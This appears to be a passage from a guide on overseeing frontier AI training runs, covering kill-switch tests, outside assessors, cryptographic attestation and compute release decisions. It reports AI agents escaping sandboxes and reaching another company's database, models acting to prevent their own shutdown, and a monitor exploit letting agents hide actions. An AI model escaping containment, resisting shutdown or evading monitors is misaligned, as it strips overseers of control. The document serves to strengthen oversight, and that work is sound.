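The May 28 timer started when the stop was ordered, so the test couldn't measure harm done before anyone noticed a problem. The developer's limits allow 31 minutes between the monitor detecting something and the last action. An agent that had escaped its sandbox could send 18.6 gigabytes out of the cluster in that time, enough to hold hundreds of millions of passwords. If the monitor misses an escape, nobody will order a stop.

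Testers can narrow this gap by staging harmless escapes at unannounced times and starting the timer at the agent's first step. If the monitors caught 59 out of 59 within 15 minutes, the table's 5% would apply to detection as well, though only for the kinds of escape the testers could imagine.

By the time a kill switch is used, some effects will already be outside the cluster. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the July agents reached test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. Stopping them at OpenAI could not have undone any changes they had made on another company's servers. The developer can at least log outgoing traffic, list whom to call at the companies its systems can reach, and practise those calls.

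In RL training, each scored attempt adjusts the weights, so by the time the run is stopped, the model may have already learned from the behaviour that caused the alarm. Undoing this means going back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, which requires knowing when it began. OpenAI took eight weeks to connect the first unintended internet access with the break-in, which is longer than the example run's whole RL stage of less than three weeks.

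The test also doesn't cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Hourly checkpoints would add up to 444 copies by the end of the RL stage if nobody deleted any, and 31 people can read them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. A model in training has spread much less, so the developer can keep a register of every copy and have someone outside the team search the storage systems for unlisted ones, though finding none wouldn't rule out a stolen copy.

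People may also be unwilling to give the order, and a successful test of the mechanism does not rule that out. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying a termination system went off course right after launch and crashed near a village. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China had decided not to fire the system for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest that hundreds of people died.

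An engineer who stops the example run might idle the whole cluster over a false alarm. A rehearsal doesn't carry that risk, so it reveals little about whether people will hesitate during the real run. Unannounced stops during the real run are better evidence. It would also help if managers promised in writing not to punish unnecessary stops, and kept that promise the first time one cost them money.

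Automating the decision to stop removes human hesitation. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human operator takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. Acting quickly leads to some mistaken stops, but people make them too. In 2017 a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it because of a programming error in equipment on the ground. Because a paused training attempt can resume and a destroyed rocket can't be recovered, software can pause training on much weaker evidence than a launch operator would need to destroy a rocket.

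The agents in the test were simple scripts, and a model may behave differently. In some published experiments, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown (The Indian Express, 2026). Tests with scripts can't measure how likely this is, and even results from testing the current checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

The best response is to make the stop work without the model's cooperation. Some of the scripts should ignore every request to finish, so that the test fails if the switch relies on such requests. Reviewers should confirm that nothing inside a sandbox can reach the systems that carry out the stop. The red team can then have the strongest available model attack those systems in an isolated copy of the cluster. As with the containment entry, a higher score on the hacking tasks should cancel the result.

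### Should the law require kill switches?

Supporters of a mandate point out that AI companies have no general legal duty to be able to shut their systems down. According to Nairametrics, Representative Ted Lieu says this matters more now that AI is beginning to make financial transactions and control transport. Nathaniel Moran, his co-sponsor on the AI Kill Switch Act, wants AI to keep advancing while people remain able to control it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident* lists ControlAI and four other advocacy groups among the bill's backers.

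Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells security software, makes a more modest case in ITPro. He doesn't think a switch would make AI secure by itself, but it would set a minimum for emergencies and give customers something to verify besides the vendor's word. A legal duty could also make the order easier to give. According to Reason, a company that defied an emergency order under the bill could be fined up to $20 million a day, far more than the $3 million a day that the example run's idle chips cost. (The bill probably wouldn't cover the example run itself.)

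Others think the whole idea is misleading. Adam Thierer, who worries about a false baseline of safety, also argues that the July agents did roughly what OpenAI had directed them to do and found security holes along the way. He doesn't think this makes a government-mandated switch the right remedy. He has a point about July, because a switch helps only once somebody decides to use it, and the main failures were in containment and in recognising the warnings.

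The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. It says this is partly because AI services run in many data centres, with backup systems that keep work going when one centre fails. This makes a product with millions of users very hard to shut down, but a training run on a single cluster is much easier to stop.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight, especially if officials acted too readily or without clear standards. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model. But Barlet expects clear rules to encourage adoption in the long run, since uncertainty often holds companies back more than regulation does.

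Governments could also abuse the power, which can be blunt even without a kill-switch law. In 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq, the company could not separate American users from others, so it had to cut off everyone. Opponents can cite this as a warning about political control, while supporters can reply that a law with published criteria, and a technical ability to restrict access selectively, would have done less damage. For this reason, according to Mondaq, American technology companies are themselves seeking an objective and transparent legal framework.

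A kill switch also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who takes control of it can shut the system down. Developers can limit the damage by giving the permissions to stop and restart a run to different people, as in the example run. Someone who stole the on-call engineer's login could interrupt training and waste a lot of money, but could not restart the run with different settings.

Most of these objections are much weaker for training runs than for products. A model in training has no customers to cut off, and a mistaken stop loses at most an hour of training plus the idle time. Much of the dispute is also about who may order a stop. Lawmakers could require developers to have a tested switch for RL runs without letting any official use it, which would avoid most of the risk of political abuse. Thierer's worry about a false baseline would remain, and the best protection against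 it is keeping exaggeration out of the record.

### The example run's entry

After the May 28 test, the developer wrote in a draft entry that the engineer on call "stopped a full-size rehearsal". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the switch can stop the run. The head of safety signs a more careful version on June 1. The rows for evidence, tester and conditions for lapsing are unchanged, with the logs of the later tests attached.

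| Entry | Kill-switch verification, revised June 1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 10:00 a.m. on May 28, an engineer who expected the test ordered a stop of 125,000 scripted agents on 50,000 chips. The gateway, package store and scheduler logged no action by these agents more than 54 seconds after the order |
| Search | Staff found all 200 planted leftovers within 24 minutes. They have not practised finding kinds that the scripts didn't plant |
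| Number of tests | One pass at full size since the last repair. 59 passes in 59 varied tests on 512 chips, so the failure rate for jobs of that size is probably below 5%. No estimate for the full cluster |
| Known weakness | With the identity service off, the engineer could not stop a 512-chip job on May 31. A technician cut its power after nine minutes. Nobody has tried this on the full cluster |
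| Not tested | Time from an agent's first harmful act to the alert; agents that the model controls; an unexpected order at night under the new instructions; effects outside the cluster; copies of the weights on the test cluster or in use by staff |
| Next evidence | Unannounced stop at night in the first week of RL training; 59 staged escapes, timed from the first step; red-team attack on the stop systems in an isolated copy |

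The row on the known weakness is the most likely to delay the run. The developer could give the engineer on call a separate login that works without the identity service, which the engineers think they can build in a day. But this would change the switch, so the number of full-size passes would return to zero, and a new full-size test would cost another $250,000. If the developer starts the run without the change, it will rely on a technician to reach the power supply for 6,250 machines in time.

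## Check that the attestations are true

Employees of the developer signed every entry in the example run's record and carried out most of the tests the entries rely on. The head of safety's June 1 entry is candid about the kill switch's weaknesses, but an outsider can't tell that from reading it, because a dishonest developer could write an entry that sounds just as candid. Anyone who wants to rely on the record has to check it, and every way of checking still requires some trust.

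### Five ways to check

Relying on the developer's signature requires the most trust. The signature shows who is responsible, and in California and New York a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law. But it can't correct an honest mistake. The head of infrastructure signed the April 17 containment entry in good faith, and three days later an engineer added a connection that made it false.

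Internal auditors, employees from outside the training team, can compare the record with the systems it describes. For instance, they would have found the new connection by listing the cluster's live connections. They know the company and already have access, but they answer to the same executives as the people they are checking.

An outside reader sees internal documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and access to their most capable internal models. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A good reader will notice a weak argument but may not notice that a fact is missing, such as the April 20 connection.

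Outside testers can run their own experiments. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR (2026) test GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought, through an API like the one customers use. Such access reveals a lot about the model but very little about the cluster that trained it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research separately proposes that outsiders also assess the training run, including its intermediate checkpoints, RL environments and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

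Technical proof relies on mathematics or hardware instead of somebody's word, so it requires the least trust in people, but it can convincingly prove the wrong thing. A cryptographic check of the gateway's settings on May 4 would have correctly confirmed that nobody had changed them, but it would not have revealed the error. For this error, an ordinary employee with a list of connections was a better check than several that were more independent.

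### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, both for accounts and for non-financial claims such as a company's carbon emissions. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. Neither level means certainty or corresponds to a fixed probability.

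Suppose an outside assessor spends June 2 and 3 on the example run. For limited assurance on the kill switch, she reads the test report, interviews the engineer who gave the order and checks that the attached logs end after 54 seconds. For reasonable assurance, she would take the logs directly from the gateway, package store and scheduler, confirm that the rehearsal used all 50,000 chips, and schedule another full-size stop at an hour she chose. That stop would cost $250,000, so the developer settles for limited assurance.

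The assessor is asked for reasonable assurance on a narrower claim, that 31 people can read the weights. She exports the list of accounts from the storage system instead of accepting the list in the record, and finds 32. An administrator had created the extra account for the May 26 test and forgotten to delete it. The developer deletes it the same afternoon and notes the error in the containment entry.

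An opinion of this kind covers whether an entry is true, not whether the run is safe. For example, the assessor could give reasonable assurance that testers had spent only three days attacking the sandbox by May 14, even though that would be too few.

Auditors also need specific criteria to judge a claim against, such as "closed to sandboxes, including DNS" instead of "well contained", which is too vague to audit. Few criteria are shared so far. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could do rigorous third-party assessments, and that a lack of technical standards could lead them to design their research inconsistently.

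Some researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier developers. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. A two-day visit would rank near the bottom. The researchers think even the best current AI assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

### What each check can confirm

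A signature alone confirms none of the four fields, so the table starts with internal audit.

| Field | Internal audit | Outside reader | Outside tester | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Yes: who attended, who dissented, who decided | Partly: whether the argument holds, but not what it left out | Partly: whether the checkpoint's abilities match the forecast | Only that nobody has altered the file since signing |
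| Containment level | Yes, by comparing the entry with live connections and accounts | Only whether the entry is consistent and complete on paper | Yes, for the routes the tester tries | That software and settings match the record, but not that they are free of flaws |
| Red-team status | Yes: hours spent, findings, repairs | Partly: whether the scope was sensible | Yes, by repeating old attacks and trying new ones | That the tested version is the running version, but not how hard anyone tried |
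| Kill-switch verification | Yes, by comparing the claim with the logs | Only whether the list of targets has gaps | Yes, by choosing the time and watching the stop | The time of the last logged action, but not whether somebody will give the order |

The quality of a judgement is the hardest thing to confirm. The file would look the same whether the three reviewers with vetoes read the safety case carefully or signed it in a hurry.

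### The four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the models' capabilities and safeguards. The company has since given outsiders more access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its internal systems.

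| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, RL records with rewards and reasoning, monitoring systems | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
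| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including what its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

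Apollo Research has the most specific remit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, which correspond to the four claims mentioned earlier. Apollo Research will examine the effect of training, the detectability of a model's reasoning, whether evaluations can provoke subversion, and whether subversion has occurred during internal use.

OpenAI decides much of what the Apollo team will see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees the team may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

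Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can't publish it until OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers can then at least ask why.

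Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks, but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. They can request more access during the six-week pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the uncut report. The two organisations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

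Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about internal-only models. That restriction would be a serious problem for anyone checking a training run, because a model in training is always internal. If an assessor under the same rule found that a run's safety case was wrong, the board committee would learn of it, but the public and any outside body holding the registration record would not.

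The four agreements deal with alignment, monitoring and the tests behind safety cases, so they are mostly relevant to the review and red-team fields. None is mainly about containment or the kill switch.

An exercise from July 21 to August 11 came closer to testing the barriers. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to internal code and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a potential way for Codex agents, which write software, to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI's staff had not publicly reported either flaw, and two outsiders found both within three weeks, which is a good argument for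 giving outsiders access.

### Is this what Altman promised?

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

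Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It compares the agreements with METR's standard from October, under which independent investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

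The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so they know what such negotiations involve.

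OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this includes source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessor needs. CNA notes that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and some of what these assessors will see would be valuable to a competitor.

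The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The agreements are still considerably better than nothing, and a first phase with published restrictions is easier to improve than a vague promise. The lack of Slack access seems to be the most important gap for checking a safety record. An outsider who read staff discussions might have told the leaders of the July security response about the message board another team had noticed in May, but one who could see only approved documents probably wouldn't have known about it.

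With full access, assessors would have far too much to read. One attempt in the example run is 50,000 tokens long, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Six assessors working full-time for four months could read about 1,600 of the run's 200 million attempts. They would have to use AI to search the rest, as the investigators of the July incident did. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

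Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, but as of late November it has no known published terms for embedded evaluators. OpenAI has at least published something that people can criticise. METR lists Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as a partner in piloting frontier risk assessments, but taking part in a pilot doesn't give outsiders a standing place inside the company.

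### Proof that needs less trust

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The head of infrastructure can therefore sign the hash of the network settings on May 13 and give it to an outsider without revealing the settings. If there is a dispute in July, the developer produces the file, and the outsider recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the signed one. Software companies already sign their products this way.

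The same method works for data. Suppose the example run's training data fill a million files. The developer hashes every file, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. An assessor who holds that last hash can later check any single file using about 20 other hashes, without seeing the other files. The check would show whether the file was part of the declared data, but not whether the run used those data.

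Logs can use hashes too. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing every hash after it. A developer that controls the whole log could still recalculate the later hashes, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Web browsers rely on public logs built on similar principles to expose fraudulent website certificates. OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of agents' actions, but no frontier developer is known to deposit such hashes with an outsider for a training run. Hashes also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

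To confirm what happened in a run, an assessor could repeat parts of it. Suppose the developer keeps the example run's hourly checkpoints from 1,000 hours of pre-training and used undeclared data in 5% of those hours. The assessor picks 20 hours at random and reruns them from the saved checkpoints. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a bad hour is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Each hour costs $125,000 to repeat, so the check costs $2.5 million, or 2% of the cost of pre-training. Chips that add numbers in a different order give slightly different results, so the assessor must allow for small differences, and a clever developer might hide something within that allowance. The check is still a research proposal for frontier runs.

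Secure hardware is more developed. Some data-centre chips can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement of which software is running there. Anyone checking that statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that this alone isn't enough for a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer can't see the questions and the assessor can't see the model. An enclave normally protects one user from the cloud provider, but here two users of the same machine need protection from each other. They can get it by agreeing in advance on open-source code for the enclave to run.

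An assessor could then load secret hacking tasks, the developer could load a checkpoint, and both would receive only the score. An outsider could therefore confirm the 31% in the example run's May review without holding the weights. MINT describes an evaluation with Singapore's AI Safety Institute that used a private set of prompts. Extending the method from testing a model to verifying a whole frontier training run is still a proposal.

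Outsiders could also compare declared compute with actual use. A cloud provider already knows how many chip-hours it has billed, and electricity use gives a rough cross-check. The example run declares 1.04e26 FLOP, which takes 72 million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' theoretical peak. At 60%, the same chip-hours would yield 1.56e26 FLOP, well past the 1.2e26 at which the March review lapses. Confirming the declared figure therefore requires measuring what percentage of peak the chips reach, as well as counting chip-hours.

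Compute monitoring is even worse at catching small runs. An undeclared RL run of 1e24 FLOP would need about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total, which would fall within the margin of error. Like the legal thresholds, compute monitoring is therefore more useful for pre-training than for RL. Routine monitoring by an authority is only a proposal, since no such system is known to cover frontier runs.

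### Who may soon ask for proof

In September, Jack Clark asked whether a third party could verify a company's kill switch. Rai reports that he thought society might eventually want rules about this. The example run's May 28 test wouldn't satisfy a rule requiring third-party verification, because employees gave the order and timed the result. An outside assessor would have to choose when to run the test and collect the logs.

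California may get there first. The recommendations on independently checked shutoffs that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September 2026 won't oblige any developer to open its doors, but they could become the basis of a bill. (The federal AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would have officials verify compliance only after an emergency order.)

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require independent audits from 2027. A developer preparing for an audit should find out early whether the auditor will examine individual runs or only the company's general framework, because an auditor could approve the framework without looking at the record of any run.

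OpenAI says its new assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that picked a lenient auditor would face embarrassment at most.

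Courts can demand more than any voluntary assessor, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. A safety record with dates and signatures would be an obvious one to request. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, which OpenAI can contest.

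### How a check can mislead

An assessor's evidence can be out of date before anyone reads it. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21 and published their summary on October 22, 93 days later. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. It says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The summary may therefore describe flaws that no longer exist and miss new ones.

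Some delay is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix flaws before publication. But 93 days is five times as long as the example run's RL stage. An assessor who finds a serious flaw during a run should tell the people who can stop the run that same day, and publish later.

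An assessor may also depend on the company under assessment. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens, and could hardly do the assessments without them. A company can decline to invite a harsh critic back. METR discloses at the start of its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report, so readers can at least allow for that. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down.

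Economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had been choosing and paying the auditor who measured its pollution. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. A state that requires audits of AI developers could copy this fairly cheaply, although there are so few qualified assessors that it may not have many to assign.

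Finally, a record can be true but describe something other than the run being registered. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's word that the final version was sound. The Institute's earlier tests were of a version that customers never received.

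The developer in the example could make this mistake in several places. Its short RL run used the task set from before the team repaired 212 of the tasks, and its 59 small kill-switch tests used about 1% of the chips. OpenAI advises evaluators to record the configuration they tested, the method they used and the effort they allowed. An assessor should also compare hashes of the tested software, settings and checkpoint with those of the job waiting to start. If they differ, the developer has to explain the difference or repeat the test.

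## Release the compute and keep the record current

By June 3 the example run's record is nearly complete, and an outside assessor has found only one small error in it. But an engineer could still start RL training that evening without anyone's permission, unless the software that allocates the chips checks the record first.

### A gate in the scheduler

The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines. In the example run, anyone who launches a job has to give the scheduler the number of a registration record. A separate record service then checks that:

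- the right people have signed every required entry
- no entry is void
- the job matches the configuration in the record
- the job uses no more chips than the latest decision released

If any check fails, the job doesn't start. Otherwise the record service issues a one-hour permit. The scheduler renews the permit every hour as long as the job passes the same checks, and pauses the job if a renewal fails.

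To compare configurations, the developer hashes the starting checkpoint, the training software, the RL tasks, the graders, the monitors and a fresh list of live network connections. The developer includes the list to catch connections like the one on April 20, which a hash of the gateway's settings would have missed.

Engineers also adjust many things that have no bearing on safety. If every adjustment needed new signatures, they would soon demand a way round the gate, so the record fixes only what a signed entry relies on. Deciding what to include takes some judgement. For example, the record fixes the maximum length of an attempt, which looks like an ordinary training setting, because nobody has tested the monitors on attempts longer than 200,000 tokens.

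An hourly permit can't replace the kill switch, because 125,000 agents take about 45 million actions in an hour. The permit is meant to catch entries that have gone out of date unnoticed, while the engineer on call handles emergencies. If the record service goes down, the run pauses when its permit expires, which costs $125,000 an hour. Letting the run continue would be cheaper, but then agents could disable the gate by overloading the service.

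The gate applies only to people who have to use the scheduler. The six cloud administrators can create machines without it, so an internal auditor checks the running machines against the permits every day.

The closest known practice is OpenAI's rule that a research job needs an identity number, and an approved safety case if a model works as an agent. There is no public account of whether software enforces the safety-case requirement or whether changing the configuration cancels the approval.

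### Filing after the start

If the developer instead had two weeks after RL training began to file its record, the run would be 76% complete by the deadline and the model would have made about 150 million attempts. An official who then found a gap in the kill-switch field would have to order a stop and defend the order against a company losing $3 million a day. With a gate, the run would not start until somebody filled the gap.

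One advantage of filing after launch, instead of signing the record beforehand, is that the record can describe the job actually running rather than a plan. The hourly comparison gives the example run some of that benefit.

### One incomplete field

The three people with vetoes meet on June 4. The kill-switch field is incomplete because the engineer on call can't order a stop when the identity service is down. Building a separate login takes a day. The red team needs another day to attack it, since someone could use it to sabotage the run. The full-size test follows on the third day.

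Refusing to start would leave 50,000 chips idle for three days and cost $9 million, or 16% of the roughly $56 million cost of RL training. That includes the $250,000 test, which is the price of two hours on the cluster.

The developer could also release a tenth of the compute, but it has to specify whether that means a tenth of the running time or a tenth of the chips. Using every chip for a tenth of the time would allow 125,000 agents to run for 44 hours. Using a tenth of the chips would allow 12,500 agents to run, few enough to fit in one hall with its own power switch. A technician could stand by that switch day and night, with a phone that doesn't depend on the identity service.

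| Decision on June 4 | Agents at work | Cost of idle chips over three days | How to stop during an identity outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | $9 million | No need |
| Release 5,000 chips | 12,500 | $8.1 million | One technician at the hall's power switch |
| Waive the condition | 125,000 | None | Technicians cut power to 6,250 machines |

A simple estimate supports waiving the condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that staff will need the switch during RL training, and the identity service is down 0.1% of the time. If outages are independent of the need for the switch, the chance of needing it during an outage is one in 10,000. Spending $9 million to remove that risk makes sense only if the average harm would exceed $90 billion.

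But agents can cause outages, as they did in July when they overloaded OpenAI's package store. If one emergency in ten comes with an identity outage, the chance rises to one in 100 and the break-even harm falls to $900 million. Nobody knows the true share, and the case for a waiver depends almost entirely on it.

The three release 5,000 chips until 9 a.m. on June 7. This saves only $900,000 compared with refusing, so the better reason to do it is what they can learn. The model makes about 3.2 million attempts in three days. If it tries to escape in one of every million, the monitors should face about three real escape attempts while the number of agents is still manageable. The engineers build the new login in an isolated copy of the cluster and install it only after the run has paused for the test.

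If the three had waived the condition, the record should have stated who waived it, why, what protection replaced the missing one and when the waiver expired. It should also have included any advice they overruled. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A reader who sees only the final approval can't tell whether the group agreed with it.

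### A new decision at each stage

After the kill switch passes its test on June 7, the three release all 50,000 chips, but only until the run reaches the checkpoint a quarter of the way through RL training. They decide whether to continue there and again at the halfway point. If each decision pauses the run for four hours, the two pauses together cost $1 million.

OpenAI released compute in a similar way after the July incident, reviewing research workloads one by one. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments. This order is sensible because such work can produce the evidence that the remaining jobs need.

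A decision based on a test score needs a precise score. Suppose the halfway checkpoint solves 94 of 200 hacking tasks, or 47%. The true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 54%, so nobody can tell whether the model has passed the 50% limit at which several entries lapse. With 2,000 attempts, the margin shrinks to about two points either way, and the computing costs less than $600.

Staged release works less well for abilities that appear late in the run. The model that trains on the first tenth of the chips in June is barely different from the one the team tested in May, so three days without incident are weak evidence about the last week of the run.

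### Events that void an entry

| Event | Entries that lapse | What happens to the run | What renews the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool or network access | Containment, red-team status, kill switch | Software blocks the change; if it got through, the run pauses | Attacks on the new route and another stop test |
| Capability above forecast | Safety review, containment, sandbox red-teaming | Pauses at the checkpoint | A new forecast and attacks by a stronger model |
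| Security flaw | Containment, and any other entry that relies on the flawed part | Pauses if agents can reach the flaw | A patch, then repeated attacks with variations |
| An agent crosses a barrier | Safety review and containment | Stops, through the kill switch | An explanation of the cause and a new decision |
| Changed grader | Safety review, red-teaming of RL tasks | Drops the affected tasks and continues | A search for ways to cheat the new grader |

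The last column matters because a repair alone doesn't restore an entry. After May 26, engineers fixed the example run's kill switch by changing how the run revokes keys. The red team had already attacked the part they changed, so that part of the red-team entry lapsed until testers repeated their attacks on June 2. A developer that treats the four fields as separate forms will miss such connections.

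Developers can't rely on public warnings to learn about every flaw. OpenAI's red-team agents found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times reports that someone had fixed the root cause in Brotli's source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability, but no new version came out at the time. A company running the latest release would still have had the flaw months later, and a rule that voided entries only for published vulnerabilities would not have voided that company's entry.

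If 20 voiding events each stopped the example run for four hours, the stoppages would cost $10 million, and managers would press staff to classify the next event as minor. Pausing only the affected part helps where that is safe, as with the grader.

The record has to stay open after the run ends, because evidence about what agents did can arrive late. OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. If a similar review in October found that an agent in the example run had crossed a barrier in June, the developer should still correct the record, because other teams may have trained new models from the June checkpoint by then.

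### The price of waiting

The example run uses 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day. At $2.50 each, that is $3 million a day, so a two-week hold costs $42 million if the hardware sits idle. RL training costs only about a third more than the hold.

But the hardware needn't sit idle during a hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during OpenAI's August pause. If the example developer found equally valuable work for 80% of its chips, a two-week hold would cost $8.4 million. Planning such work before a review makes it easier for the reviewers to refuse approval.

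Monitoring costs much less than a long hold. Based on OpenAI's 20% estimate, monitoring the example run would cost $2.8 million, the same as 22 hours of the whole cluster. A two-week hold with idle hardware costs as much as monitoring 15 such runs, so better monitoring easily pays for itself if it makes even one long hold unnecessary.

These figures leave out the commercial cost of finishing later than a rival, which is probably what executives worry about most. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

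### Pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before ending the hold on its largest planned RL run, but its August post gave no measurable standard for ending it. The run restarted on August 28, ten days after the post, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence met a standard set in advance or managers just judged it good enough.

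The September pause, which followed the DNS incident, ended on October 1. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI first fixed the flaws its red team had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The company said the red team found no way out that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from the monitors.

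That claim is carefully limited: it does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. It is more useful than a statement that the environment is secure, because a tester could prove it wrong. But OpenAI published it on October 23, 22 days after the restart, and the example run's whole RL stage would have ended by then.

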